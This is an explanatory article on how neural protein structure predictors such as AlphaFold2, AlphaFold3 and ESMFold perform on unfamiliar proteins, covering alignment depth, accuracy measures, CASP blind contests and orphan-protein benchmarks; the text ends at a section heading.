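# Where neural predictors fail outside their training data: protein structure prediction and the comparison with aviation

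## What a structure predictor does and what counts as unfamiliar input

Protein structure prediction is the computation of a protein's three-dimensional shape from the order of its amino acids, the small molecules that link into a chain to form it. Proteins carry out most of the functions in living cells, and what a protein does depends largely on its shape. Measuring a single structure in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) counted around 100,000 unique proteins with a measured structure, compared with billions of known sequences. The paper introduced the neural network AlphaFold2, which, with its successors, now fills much of this gap with predictions. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* held over 260 million predictions in September 2026, the great majority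 for proteins with no measured structure.

*Evaluating transformer-based models for structural characterization of orphan proteins* (Seçkin, Colinet and colleagues, 2026) studied 48,681 proteins from root-knot nematodes, a genus of worms that attack crops. None of the proteins has a detectable relative outside the genus, and no laboratory has published a structure for any of them. A biologist who submits one to AlphaFold2 still receives a full set of atomic coordinates, with a score from 0 to 100 that estimates their accuracy. The score is usually low for these proteins. When it is high, the biologist has no experimental structure, either of the protein or of a relative, to check the model against.

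A high score does not show that a predicted structure is correct. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, found an AlphaFold2 model of a shortened form of human myoglobin in a public database. The model scores 94.3 but is physically improbable. Unlike the worm proteins, myoglobin has many relatives, but nobody has measured the shape of the shortened form either.

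### Sequence, fold and family

A protein's sequence is the list of its amino acids, written with one letter for each of the twenty kinds. Each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. In water the chain folds up, mostly because water-repelling residues gather on the inside and hydrogen bonds and electric charges hold parts of the chain together. Short stretches form spirals (alpha helices) or extended strands (beta strands), which biologists call secondary structure. The fold is the overall arrangement of the chain in space. Huang, Kong and colleagues (2023) explain in *Protein Structure Prediction* that predicting structure from sequence should be possible because an unfolded protein usually returns to its original shape under suitable conditions, which means the sequence must contain the necessary information.

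Extracting that information from physics alone has taken a great deal of computation, and evolutionary relationships between proteins offer an easier way. Homologs are proteins that share an ancestor, and biologists usually recognise them by their similar sequences. Shape evolves more slowly than sequence, so homologs tend to share a fold. An orphan protein is a natural protein with no detectable homolog outside its own species or a narrow group of species.

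Homologs are useful even if nobody has solved the structure of any of them. A multiple sequence alignment (MSA) is a table that lines up a protein's sequence with those of its homologs, position by position. Here is a small invented one:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein of interest | M | A | **K** | L | G | S | **E** | V |
| Homolog A | M | S | **K** | L | G | T | **E** | V |
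| Homolog B | M | A | **E** | L | G | A | **K** | I |
| Homolog C | M | T | **E** | L | G | T | **K** | V |
| Homolog D | M | S | **D** | L | G | A | **R** | V |
| Homolog E | M | T | **R** | L | G | S | **D** | I |

Positions 1, 4 and 5 never change, which suggests that the protein needs those residues. Positions 2, 6 and 8 vary with no obvious pattern. Positions 3 and 7 change together, which biologists call coevolution. In every row, one of the two has a positive charge (K or R) and the other a negative charge (E or D), probably because the two residues touch. Opposite charges attract, so reversing the charge at position 3 alone would have weakened the protein, and the lineages that survived were those in which position 7 changed as well. If the two residues do touch, the chain must bend back on itself to bring them together.

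Six sequences are too few to prove anything. A protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs of positions, and in a small table some pairs will vary together by chance. Two positions may also vary together because both touch a third. Direct coupling analysis, a statistical method from 2011, removes many of these indirect links, but it needs many sequences that differ from one another. MSA depth is therefore a count of sufficiently different homologs. Jumper and colleagues compute it by having sequences that are at least 80% identical share their weight, so a thousand near-copies add very little.

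### AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3: networks that take an alignment

AlphaFold2 first uses standard tools to search sequence databases, one of which covers about 2.2 billion sequences, and align the homologs they find. It also retrieves a few homologs' known structures, called templates, if any exist.

The network then works on two tables of numbers. The alignment table has a row for each sequence and a column for each residue. The pair table has an entry for every pair of residues and comes to encode their relative positions. A stack of 48 processing blocks, the Evoformer, updates both tables. For every two columns of the alignment table, each block multiplies the values within each sequence, sums the products across sequences, and adds the result to the pair table. The pair table can therefore capture joint variation like that at positions 3 and 7. It also influences how the network weighs the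 alignment. Each block also adjusts the pair entries in triangles, because the distances between three points have to be consistent. If residue A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

The structure module then treats each residue as a free-floating rigid piece. It starts with all the pieces at the same point and shifts and turns them over several rounds until they form a folded chain. The whole network then runs again with its own output as additional input, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling.

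AlphaFold3 is a co-folding model, which means it predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules bound to it, including DNA, RNA and small molecules (ligands). Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, reduced the alignment stage to four blocks and replaced the structure module with a diffusion module. In training, this module learns to recover the true atomic coordinates from copies with random noise added. To make a prediction, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. Different random starts give different structures, and the standard procedure generates 25 and keeps the one with the highest confidence.

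Judging a model by eye can mislead because the diffusion module produces sharp local geometry even where the network is uncertain about position, and it can produce plausible-looking structure in regions that have none. Abramson and colleagues reduced this false structure by adding training data from an earlier AlphaFold version, which predicts such regions as long loose loops. AlphaFold3 has a smaller alignment stage but still depends on alignments, and its accuracy drops when the MSA is shallow.

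### ESMFold and OmegaFold: networks that take one sequence

A protein folds in a cell without using the sequences of its relatives. In *High-resolution de novo structure prediction from primary sequence*, a talk on OmegaFold, Peng (2022) argued that a predictor should therefore not need them either, and noted that orphan proteins and antibodies often lack a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). OmegaFold and Meta AI's ESMFold both take a single sequence as input and use a protein language model in place of the MSA.

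ESMFold uses a language model called ESM-2. Training hides random amino acids in a sequence, and the model assigns a probability to each of the twenty amino acids at every hidden position. If p is the probability given to the correct amino acid, training minimises the sum of −log p over the hidden positions. *Endowing protein language models with structural knowledge*, a paper that builds on ESM-2, puts ESM-2's training data at roughly 65 million distinct sequences. This stage uses no protein structures. A folding section, with a structure module derived from AlphaFold2's, learns separately to turn the language model's internal values into coordinates.

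Lin, Akin and colleagues (2022), in *Language models of protein sequences at the scale of evolution*, reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold2's, but only for sequences with low perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly the language model, ESM-2, predicts hidden amino acids. A perplexity of 1 means it is certain about every one, and 20 is what uniform guessing among the twenty kinds would give. Zhang and colleagues point out that accuracy closely follows the number of relatives a protein has in the training data. That number would be expected to make no difference if ESM-2 had learned the physics of folding.

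To find where this dependence comes from, they changed each residue of a protein to each of the twenty amino acids in turn and recorded how ESM-2's probabilities shifted at all the other positions. This gives a table of which positions depend on which, without any alignment. Across 1,431 proteins, 80% of the strongest long-range pairs in these tables were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard coevolution calculation on alignments. ESM-2 therefore appears to store in its weights the family statistics that AlphaFold2 obtains anew for each protein.

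Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of a sequence ESM-2 needs to predict contacts. They hid everything except two touching segments of 11 residues each, then gradually uncovered the neighbouring residues. For segments close together in the chain, uncovering about 16 residues on each side restored half of the contacts, and uncovering neighbours was roughly three times as effective as uncovering random residues. In the starch-binding protein SusD, a contact between two helices was missing with 13 extra residues on each side and complete with 14. This suggests that ESM-2 stores pairs of short motifs that go together, although the experiment does not rule out that it also stores whole folds. If it stores only motif pairs, an orphan can benefit only from motifs it shares with proteins in the training data.

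### How to measure agreement with experiment

Three measures compare a predicted structure with an experimental one, and a fourth, pLDDT, is the network's estimate of its prediction's accuracy. The cutoffs below are conventions, and the one for lDDT is the least settled.

| Measure | What it captures | Scale | Usually taken as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSD | Typical distance between matching atoms after superposition | From 0 Å upwards, lower is better | Below 2 Å |
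| TM-score | Agreement of the overall fold, corrected for length | 0 to 1 | Above 0.5 (same fold) |
| lDDT | Agreement of distances within each neighbourhood | 0 to 100 | Above 70 |
| pLDDT | The network's estimate of its own lDDT | 0 to 100 | Above 70; above 90 is very high |

Root-mean-square deviation (RMSD) is computed by laying the model over the experimental structure, squaring the distance between each pair of matching atoms, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The unit is the ångström (Å), a ten-billionth of a metre; a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. For ligands, the usual procedure is to align the protein's pocket first and then compute the RMSD of the ligand alone.

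Squaring makes RMSD very sensitive to a few large errors. TM-score limits their influence by averaging 1/(1 + (d/d₀)²) over all residues, where d₀ depends on the length of the protein and is about 3.7 Å for 100 residues. Suppose a model places 90 of 100 residues perfectly but puts the other 10, which form a loose tail, 20 Å from their correct positions. With the 90 correct residues superposed, the RMSD is 6.3 Å, which suggests a failed prediction, while the TM-score is 0.90.

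The local distance difference test (lDDT) compares distances between atoms within each structure, so it needs no superposition. It uses pairs of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure and calculates the fraction of their distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. The score is the average of the four fractions. A model with two correct domains packed wrongly against each other can still have a high lDDT but will have a poor RMSD.

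The p in pLDDT stands for "predicted". During training the true structure is known, so the lDDT of each residue can be calculated, and a small part of the network learns to predict it. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, a companion to the AlphaFold2 paper, defines pLDDT as an estimate, for each residue, of how well the prediction would agree with an experimental structure. The network learns to make this estimate from solved proteins, just as it learns to predict structure, so the estimate's reliability on unfamiliar proteins needs separate testing.

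### The Protein Data Bank and training cutoffs

The solved structures come from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of experimentally determined structures. To test a network on proteins it has not trained on, researchers normally set a training cutoff and exclude structures published after that date from the training data. AlphaFold2's cutoff is 30 April 2018, and Jumper and colleagues tested it on 10,795 chains released later. AlphaFold3's cutoff is 30 September 2021. PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 protein–ligand structures, contains entries from 2021 onwards, so Abramson and colleagues trained a separate version of AlphaFold3 for this benchmark, with a cutoff of 30 September 2019.

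A test protein can be familiar even if its structure dates from after the training cutoff. Laboratories often solve a known protein again with a different ligand, or solve a close relative of it, and the new entry may be nearly identical to one from years before. For this reason, Abramson and colleagues exclude chains with more than 40% sequence identity to a training chain from several of their tests, though they applied no such filter to PoseBusters. The cutoff also applies only to structures, so a language model may well have trained on a test protein's sequence before anyone solved its structure.

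### Senses of unfamiliar input

A protein is "outside the training distribution" if it is unlike the examples the model learned from. It can differ from them in several ways, and may differ in some but not others.

The worm proteins have no homologs outside their genus, so their sequences are unfamiliar, but their folds may be familiar. About 20% of them seem to descend from older families, with sequences that have changed beyond recognition, and biologists generally assume that such proteins keep at least part of the ancestral fold. Another 16% or so seem to have newly emerged from DNA that did not previously code for protein, and there is little prior knowledge about these. The origin of the rest is unclear.

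A protein's fold can be new to the PDB even when sequence databases contain many relatives of the protein, since sequencing is much cheaper than structure determination. AlphaFold2 then has an alignment to work from but no structure to copy, and it can still do well. Jumper and colleagues show that it correctly packed together the domains of a 2,180-residue viral RNA polymerase with no structural homologs.

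A ligand may bind in an unfamiliar way to an entirely familiar protein. The PDB may contain an enzyme dozens of times, always with similar molecules in the same pocket, but a new drug candidate may sit in that pocket the other way round. A ligand's position and orientation are called its pose, and a new pose is unfamiliar input that comparing protein sequences would not reveal. The reverse also occurs. AlphaFold3 predicted a complex of two bacterial proteins with a novel fold, AziU3/U2, and placed the ligand with an RMSD of 1.92 Å, just inside the usual limit.

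Many proteins have more than one shape. Cereblon, a human protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around certain drugs. Abramson and colleagues report that AlphaFold3 predicts the closed shape in both situations. A search for similar sequences would not reveal this failure, because the network models the protein's closed shape well and misses only the open one.

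Finally, evolution would be unlikely to produce or keep some sequences as working proteins. One example is the shortened myoglobin, which lacks the part of the chain that forms two helices but otherwise closely matches a protein that has been in the PDB for decades. AlphaFold2, OmegaFold and ESMFold all predict that the rest of the chain keeps its normal structure to within about 1 Å. Without the two helices, that structure has a cleft lined with water-repelling residues, and Zhang and colleagues consider it more likely that the real chain does not fold at all. The input is very familiar by sequence similarity, but it poses a different physical problem from the full-length protein in the PDB.

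### What "black box" means here

Anyone can download the weights of AlphaFold2, the numbers set by training, and follow the arithmetic from a sequence to a structure. To see the stages in between, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, which gave 192 intermediate structures for each protein over four passes through the network. For LmrP, a bacterial transport protein, the correct shape appeared within the first few blocks. For ORF8, a SARS-CoV-2 protein, the network rearranged helices and strands through nearly its full depth.

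The predictor is a black box in the narrower sense that nobody can work out from its weights which proteins it will get wrong. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the field still lacked theories to interpret these networks, and Seçkin and colleagues found in 2026 that no comprehensive theory yet explains why and when the failures occur. Researchers have had to find the limits by measurement. For example, Jumper and colleagues plotted AlphaFold2's accuracy against MSA depth for proteins with known structures and found that accuracy drops when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences. They hypothesized that the network needs the alignment to find a protein's rough shape but needs it much less to refine that shape.

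## Blind prediction contests

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994, tests predictors on protein structures that nobody has published yet. This avoids a problem with testing a network on structures published after its training cutoff. Those answers are already public, so readers have to trust that the developers applied the cutoff properly.

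### How a round works

Structural biologists tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. The organisers publish the sequences, research groups submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental coordinates. For the 2026 round, CASP17, the organisers planned to release sequences from late April to the end of July and end modelling on 31 August (CASP, 2026). Assessors may not compete in the category they judge, and groups that do not describe their methods cannot give a talk at the conference.

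A group normally submits up to five models for each target and lists the one it trusts most first. Some entrants are servers, programs that return models automatically within about three days. Expert groups can choose alignments and inspect models by hand.

A target's coordinates are not in the PDB when predictions are due, so no network can have trained on them and no participant can look them up. Predictors can still use a close homolog already in the PDB, so how unfamiliar a target is depends on what was known about its relatives at the time.

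CASP16, held in 2024, is the latest round with published assessments. The organisers' overview, *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), reports 110 research groups, over 128,000 submissions and 101 targets.

### Single proteins from CASP14 to CASP16

AlphaFold2 first competed at CASP14 in 2020. That round's assessors sorted targets largely by how easily one could find a template for them. Huang and colleagues give the mean TM-scores for each class:

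| Entrant | Template easy to find (22 targets) | Template hard to find (28) | Borderline (14) | No template (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold2 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| BAKER (expert group) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Zhang-Server | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.38 |

AlphaFold2 scored as well on targets without templates as BAKER did on the easiest targets. Its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 still roughly tripled, from 0.05 on the easiest targets to 0.16 on those without templates. Part of that increase may come from how the assessors classified the targets. They also considered how well groups had predicted each one, so a protein that everyone found hard was more likely to end up in the class without templates.

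A target without a template can still have thousands of homologs with known sequences. On 29 such targets from CASP13 and CASP14, Huang and colleagues report a mean TM-score of 0.79 for AlphaFold2 with an alignment and 0.38 with the sequence alone. Lacking an alignment therefore reduced accuracy far more than lacking a template, although using only the sequence is a harsh test for a network trained on alignments.

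By CASP15, in 2022, single-protein models had become so accurate that the assessors stopped separating targets by whether a template was available. As a result, the averages since then mix familiar and unfamiliar proteins. According to *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15* (2023), the difficult targets typically had no template and few homologs, and top groups succeeded on some of them by building deeper alignments.

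The usual score for single proteins at CASP is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. It averages the percentages of residues that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their experimental positions after superposition. Assessors apply it to evaluation units, which are single domains or groups of domains whose arrangement most entrants can predict. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the entrants collectively missed no unit's fold, and called the prediction of single-domain folds "nearly solved". The median of the best scores had passed 90 at CASP14 and has risen little since. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most models now agree with experiment about as closely as experimental error allows.

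The finding that no fold was missed is based on the best model from any entrant. For some units, about 95% of groups scored below 60 even with their best model. A biologist normally has one program, so individual entrants' results are a better guide. In CASP's *groups analysis*, the highest-placed entrant, Yang-Server, averaged 87.6 over 84 domains. It scored above 80 on 69 of them and no higher than 40 on one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues also ran two public servers for comparison, AlphaFold3 and ColabFold, which runs AlphaFold2. The two had similar medians, but ColabFold had a lower average because it produced more poor models. It scored over 10 points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets, three of them viral proteins.

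Protein size had the largest effect on accuracy. Of the 21 units on which even the best model scored below 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 residues. Yuan and colleagues point out that some of this effect comes from the measure, GDT_TS. It has no correction for length, and a small error in the angle between two parts of a long chain can move distant residues by many ångströms.

The evidence on alignment depth is less clear. Yuan and colleagues found that accuracy rises with depth, but not linearly. Kryshtafovych and colleagues describe the dependence as minor but warn that CASP has had very few targets with shallow alignments. If accuracy drops when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, as it did in the AlphaFold2 developers' own tests, CASP results would show only a weak trend.

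One of the hard targets, T1207-D1, resembles the shortened myoglobin, except that here an experimental structure contradicts most of the models. Some viruses make one long protein and cut it into several working ones. The experimenters solved the structure of a 144-residue stretch that begins inside one of these working proteins and ends inside the next. It contains one complete domain and part of a second, helical one. In most models the incomplete part extends outwards as a long helix, but in the experimental structure it folds back and joins a beta sheet in the first domain. Only a few groups submitted models close to this. Yuan and colleagues hypothesise that cutting the chain changed its shape and that current methods are insensitive to such cuts. A study of similar viral proteins supports their hypothesis.

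Some disagreements between predicted and experimental structures come from errors in the experiment. Yuan and colleagues found that agreement was worse for experimental structures that break more of the rules of chemistry and physics. For three targets, an assessor used the comparison with the models to suggest improvements to the experimental structure.

### Complexes and antibodies

Many proteins work only in combination with others, so a predictor must also find how their chains fit together. CASP16 had 40 such targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report a median score of about 0.8 out of 1 for the best models, on a measure that rewards correct contacts between chains and penalises missing or invented ones. Deep learning brought a very large improvement between 2020 and 2022. The gain since then has been smaller and may be partly due to easier targets.

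Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, consider predicting protein complexes an unsolved problem. More than 30% of the 40 targets were highly challenging, and each group got only about a quarter of those right, or roughly three out of a dozen or so.

Antibodies were especially difficult. An antibody is an immune protein that recognises a specific molecule, its antigen. Coevolution can show where two proteins touch if they have interacted for millions of years, but an animal makes new antibodies within its own lifetime. So even if the antibody and the antigen each have many relatives, their alignments contain no information about how the two fit together. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* gives the same explanation for AlphaFold2's lower accuracy on interactions between hosts and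 pathogens.

One group, kozakovvajda, did much better than the others on antibodies, with a success rate above 60%. The category had only eight targets, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues rate the group's models of three of them as poor. The group's method begins with docking, a physics-based search through many ways of fitting two proteins together. *Modeling Protein–Protein and Protein–Ligand Interactions by the ClusPro Team in CASP16* describes how the group pooled docked arrangements with AlphaFold models, refined them with AlphaFold2 and rescored them all. For three antibody targets, the group reached 0.83, 0.93 and 0.93 on DockQ, a measure of interface accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

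Zhang, Yuan and colleagues see this result as a sign that approaches not centred on AlphaFold may suit such targets. Kryshtafovych and colleagues are more cautious, because the group behind the result also sampled very widely with AlphaFold, and nobody has separated the contribution of that sampling from that of the other approach.

Many groups also failed to recognise their own best models, even though CASP rates the accuracy estimates that come with models as consistently reliable. To help groups with little computing power, a team called MassiveFold gave every participant about 8,000 AlphaFold-based models for many of the targets. This helped some of the weaker groups, but participants still had to pick out any correct structure from the thousands supplied, and in general agreement with experiment did not improve.

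### RNA

The PDB contains far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. CASP16 included 42 RNA targets. For those with no related structure to use as a template, almost all predictions were poor, and the best deep learning entries did no better than older methods. The top scores showed no apparent improvement over CASP15.

The models usually predicted the standard pairs between RNA's building blocks correctly, along with the double helices these pairs form. They rarely reproduced the irregular pairs, which help hold the helices in their overall arrangement. For one target, R1205, the closest model contained none of the six irregular pairs in the experimental structure and added one that was not there. In *RNA Puzzles*, a talk on a separate series of blind RNA tests, Miao (2026) lists similar failures and warns that a plausible backbone can hide wrong long-range packing.

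Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that the shortage of training structures is the main cause. They also say that RNA may be inherently harder to predict, since its parts interact differently from those of proteins. The contest cannot separate these explanations, so the RNA results are only indirect evidence about proteins with few relatives.

The assessors tracked how familiar each RNA target was. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* marks whether each target has a template and whether it has a deep alignment. Miao also treats leakage of known structures into training as a real risk and separates template-based predictions from template-free ones.

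### CASP17 and the search for harder proteins

The CASP16 results suggested a plateau, so the organisers built CASP17 around areas where deep learning had not yet succeeded. They wrote that methods often produce accurate structures for single proteins and complexes but still have "critical weaknesses". To test these, they asked laboratories for proteins with shallow alignments, proteins from viruses and parasites, and very large assemblies. They also added a category for immune complexes, with targets unrelated to one another.

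Most of these choices concern weak evolutionary information. Some viral proteins evolve so fast that their relatives are hard to recognise, and viral alignments tend to be shallow. Two proteins that began to bind each other only recently have had little time to change together. CASP16 had too few targets of this kind to measure how much weak evolutionary information lowers accuracy. Its viral proteins scored only slightly lower than others on average, but they had some of the lowest scores.

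The organisers also list membrane proteins as a weakness because few had been tested. Kryshtafovych and colleagues had found them no harder to predict than other proteins, but that finding was based on only 15 evaluation units across three rounds.

CASP scheduled its CASP17 assessments for publication on 29 November 2026, the day before its conference in Rome. The first news of the outcome consisted of rankings. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including single proteins, complexes and immune complexes. The information came from the supercomputing centre, which was part of the winning team. The team's system expands the evolutionary information, runs several prediction engines in parallel and selects among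 their models.

A ranking does not show how accurate methods are on hard targets. The winner for immune complexes could have come first by modelling nearly all of them correctly or only a minority. Xinhua's report gives no scores and no separate result for proteins with shallow alignments, so it does not show whether methods have improved on these proteins since CASP16.

### Limits of the contest as a test

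"Nearly solved" and "critical weaknesses" can both be right because they refer to different tasks and standards. Yuan and colleagues wrote about the fold of single domains, most of which had many relatives, and counted a fold as found if any group found it. Most of the weaknesses appear where the alignment lacks the necessary information, as with antibodies and fast-evolving viral proteins. The truncated viral protein suggests another kind of failure, in which a network relies on relatives whose shape the protein no longer has.

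The number of targets limits what CASP can show about any of these. Counts of evaluation units for single proteins at CASP16 range from 54 in the organisers' overview to 84 in the contest's tables. Results on eight antibody complexes could be quite different with another eight. The targets are also not always independent. Of the 228 complexes of proteins with drug-like molecules at CASP16, 189 involved the same protein, autotaxin. All four proteins in that set were well-known drug targets with some ligand complexes already in the PDB.

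CASP targets are also limited to proteins whose structures laboratories can solve. Somebody must choose to study the protein, produce enough of it and hold it still enough to measure. Proteins with loose or changing shapes are less likely to meet these conditions, and the same is probably true of obscure proteins with no known relatives. None of the nematode orphans could have been a target, so a good average at CASP is little evidence of accuracy on such proteins.

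Entries usually come from people with more skill and computing power than ordinary users. *Boosting AlphaFold protein tertiary structure prediction through MSA engineering*, one team's account of its work at CASP16, describes tuned alignments, extensive sampling and careful ranking of the results. Yuan and colleagues found that groups with customised alignments, usually deeper than AlphaFold's own, made more accurate predictions. At the time, AlphaFold3 was available only as a web server with a limit of 20 jobs a day per account, and groups could get more samples by registering more accounts.

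These advantages make it hard to tell how much of a success is due to the network. At CASP16 the organisers tried to find out by inviting each group to submit a sixth model, built from a standard alignment that the organisers supplied. Too few groups took part for the assessors to learn much. The comparison runs of ColabFold and the AlphaFold3 server are more informative for ordinary users, but they cover the same small set of targets. Researchers who want many more proteins with few relatives have to collect them from the PDB after publication and then show that the networks had not learned from them.

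## Benchmarks on proteins with few or no relatives

The PDB supplies thousands of test proteins, compared with dozens in a CASP round, so researchers can use it to plot prediction accuracy against the number of relatives a protein has.

### Accuracy against alignment depth

The best-known curve of accuracy against MSA depth comes from the AlphaFold2 paper. Jumper and colleagues took chains released after the training cutoff and measured each chain's MSA depth as the median of the weighted depths at its positions. A known structure of a relative can make up for missing sequences, so they plotted two groups separately: 1,596 chains with templates for less than 30% of their length and 6,743 with templates for more than 60%. They left out proteins that make more than a quarter of their long-range contacts with other kinds of chain. AlphaFold2 does poorly on those for a different reason, because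 their shape depends on the chains they bind.

Prediction accuracy rises steeply with alignment depth up to about 30 sequences and barely changes above about 100. These depths are medians across the positions in the chain, so a protein can have a median depth of 100 even if its smaller domain has hardly any relatives.

Proteins with few relatives may also be unusual in other ways, such as having folds that are rare in the PDB, so the curve alone does not show that missing sequences cause the errors. A better test is to predict the same protein with fewer relatives. Jumper and colleagues did this for the CASP14 targets by removing two databases, BFD and MGnify, which contain many sequences from environmental samples such as soil. The mean GDT score fell by 0.4 points without BFD, 0.7 without MGnify, and 6.1 without both. Most targets' scores hardly changed, but a few changed by more than 20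 points, as would be expected if those few had dropped below the threshold.

*Rapidly evolving aphid gall effector proteins exhibit saposin-like folds* thinned out alignments more systematically, for proteins that aphids use to make plants grow galls. One of the proteins has 197 known homologs, and AlphaFold2 was about as accurate with random subsets of 16 as with the full alignment. For 100 other proteins of this kind, accuracy also levelled off at around 16. This is lower than 30, but the two numbers are not directly comparable because 16 is a plain count of homologs and 30 is a weighted one. The 100 proteins were also chosen from those that AlphaFold2 already predicted with high confidence.

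A 2021 review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, reported that AlphaFold2's accuracy at CASP14 was almost completely independent of alignment depth. This is compatible with a threshold above which deeper alignments barely improve accuracy. CASP14 had only 87 domains, and with both environmental databases available, most of the alignments were probably above that threshold.

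The threshold for current networks is less clear. Biohub, a research organisation, released ESMFold2 in 2026, and no depth curve for it seems to have been published. Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins* reported Biohub's claim that ESMFold2 surpasses AlphaFold3, but the comparisons Biohub highlights are for complexes, not for single proteins with few relatives. ESMFold2 can work from one sequence, but Biohub offers an alignment as an optional input to improve accuracy on difficult targets. Relatives therefore still seem to provide information that the network's language model lacks.

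### The orphan and designed-protein test sets

Proteins with no known relatives are at the far left of the curve. *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using language models from deep learning* (Chowdhury, Bouatta and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that such proteins make up about 20% of protein sequences from environmental samples, and about 11% of those from viruses and from organisms such as animals, plants and fungi. Chowdhury and colleagues had built RGN2, a network that predicts structure from one sequence with the help of a language model, and needed proteins to test it on.

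The RGN2 benchmark began with 222 proteins that were alone in their clusters in Uniclust30, a database that groups similar sequences. Of these, 196 had a structure in the PDB and were not in RGN2's training data. RGN2 was more accurate than AlphaFold2 on both accuracy measures for 51% of the 196 proteins, and AlphaFold2 was more accurate on both for 10%. The average difference was modest, at 3.5 points of GDT_TS.

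More than 95% of these proteins were in AlphaFold2's training set, which Chowdhury and colleagues warn may have inflated its scores. Although AlphaFold2 had probably trained on the correct structures, it did worse than a network that had not. Training on a structure evidently does not guarantee that AlphaFold2 can reproduce it from a single sequence.

AlphaFold2 often predicted beta strands that do not exist. In 2AXZ, a 305-residue protein made of helices, it predicted a pair of strands in a 24-residue stretch where the experimental structure has two helices joined by a bend. RGN2 got this stretch right, though AlphaFold2 did better on proteins that are rich in strands. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that RGN2 does well on helices because helices depend strongly on residues close by in the chain, which a single sequence shows.

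The journal version of this work, *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* (2022), became the usual source of test sets for proteins without relatives. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, took 77 orphans and 62 designed proteins from it to test Apple's network of that name. A designed protein is one that people or software invented, so it has no evolutionary history. SimpleFold takes its input from ESM-2, as ESMFold does, but replaces the specialised pair table and triangle updates with general-purpose network layers. These are the mean scores:

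| Test set | Network | TM-score | GDT_TS | lDDT, all atoms | lDDT, backbone | RMSD (Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 designed | SimpleFold | 0.85 | 87.7 | 80.7 | 90.6 | 2.7 |
| 62 designed | AlphaFold2 | 0.83 | 85.0 | 78.1 | 87.6 | 3.0 |
| 62 designed | ESMFold | 0.84 | 85.2 | 78.1 | 87.8 | 3.0 |
| 77 orphans | SimpleFold | 0.43 | 72.8 | 65.1 | 76.4 | 3.6 |
| 77 orphans | AlphaFold2 | 0.43 | 74.7 | 61.8 | 77.8 | 3.3 |
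| 77 orphans | ESMFold | 0.39 | 70.0 | 48.5 | 73.1 | 3.8 |

(The published table has the heading "De Novo" over both groups of results, but the accompanying text shows that the lower scores are for the orphans.)

In the orphan rows, a TM-score of 0.43 suggests that a typical model has the wrong fold, while a GDT_TS of about 75 suggests that it is fairly good. The scores probably disagree because many of the orphans are short. The distance d₀ in TM-score shrinks to about 1.3 Å for a chain of 30 residues, whereas the four distance cutoffs in GDT_TS stay the same. If every residue in a model is 1.9 Å from its correct position, GDT_TS is 75 whatever the length, but TM-score is 0.79 for a chain of 100 residues and only 0.30 for a chain of 30.

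*LightRoseTTA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same discrepancy for four other networks on versions of these sets. Their average TM-scores were 0.37 to 0.39 on the orphans and 0.62 to 0.65 on the designed proteins, but their average GDT_TS scores were much closer, at 67 to 69 and 71 to 73. Anyone who quotes only TM-scores from these benchmarks will probably overstate how much harder the orphans are. The orphans do still seem to be harder, since AlphaFold2's all-atom lDDT, which has no correction for length, is 16 points lower on them than on the designed proteins.

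The most surprising result is that ESMFold came last on every measure. It should have had an advantage on orphans if its language model made up for a missing alignment. AlphaFold2 did better with an "alignment" that contained only the protein itself. ESMFold's poor performance fits the finding by Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues that ESM-2 stores statistics about protein families, because an orphan has no family to provide those statistics. However, Wang, Peng and Yang (2022) reported that their single-sequence network, trRosettaX-Single, outperformed AlphaFold2 on orphans. The differences between networks are mostly small and, with test sets of this size, may not be meaningful.

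Most of ESMFold's shortfall is in the all-atom lDDT, which includes the side chains. Its backbone score is only 3 points below SimpleFold's. SimpleFold is also trained directly to score well on lDDT, so its lead on that measure is weak evidence that it predicts orphan structures better. On other benchmarks, the two networks failed on some of the same proteins, predicting most helices and strands correctly but arranging them wrongly. Wang, Lu and colleagues attribute these shared failures to the language model that both networks use.

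### Which targets predate the training cutoffs

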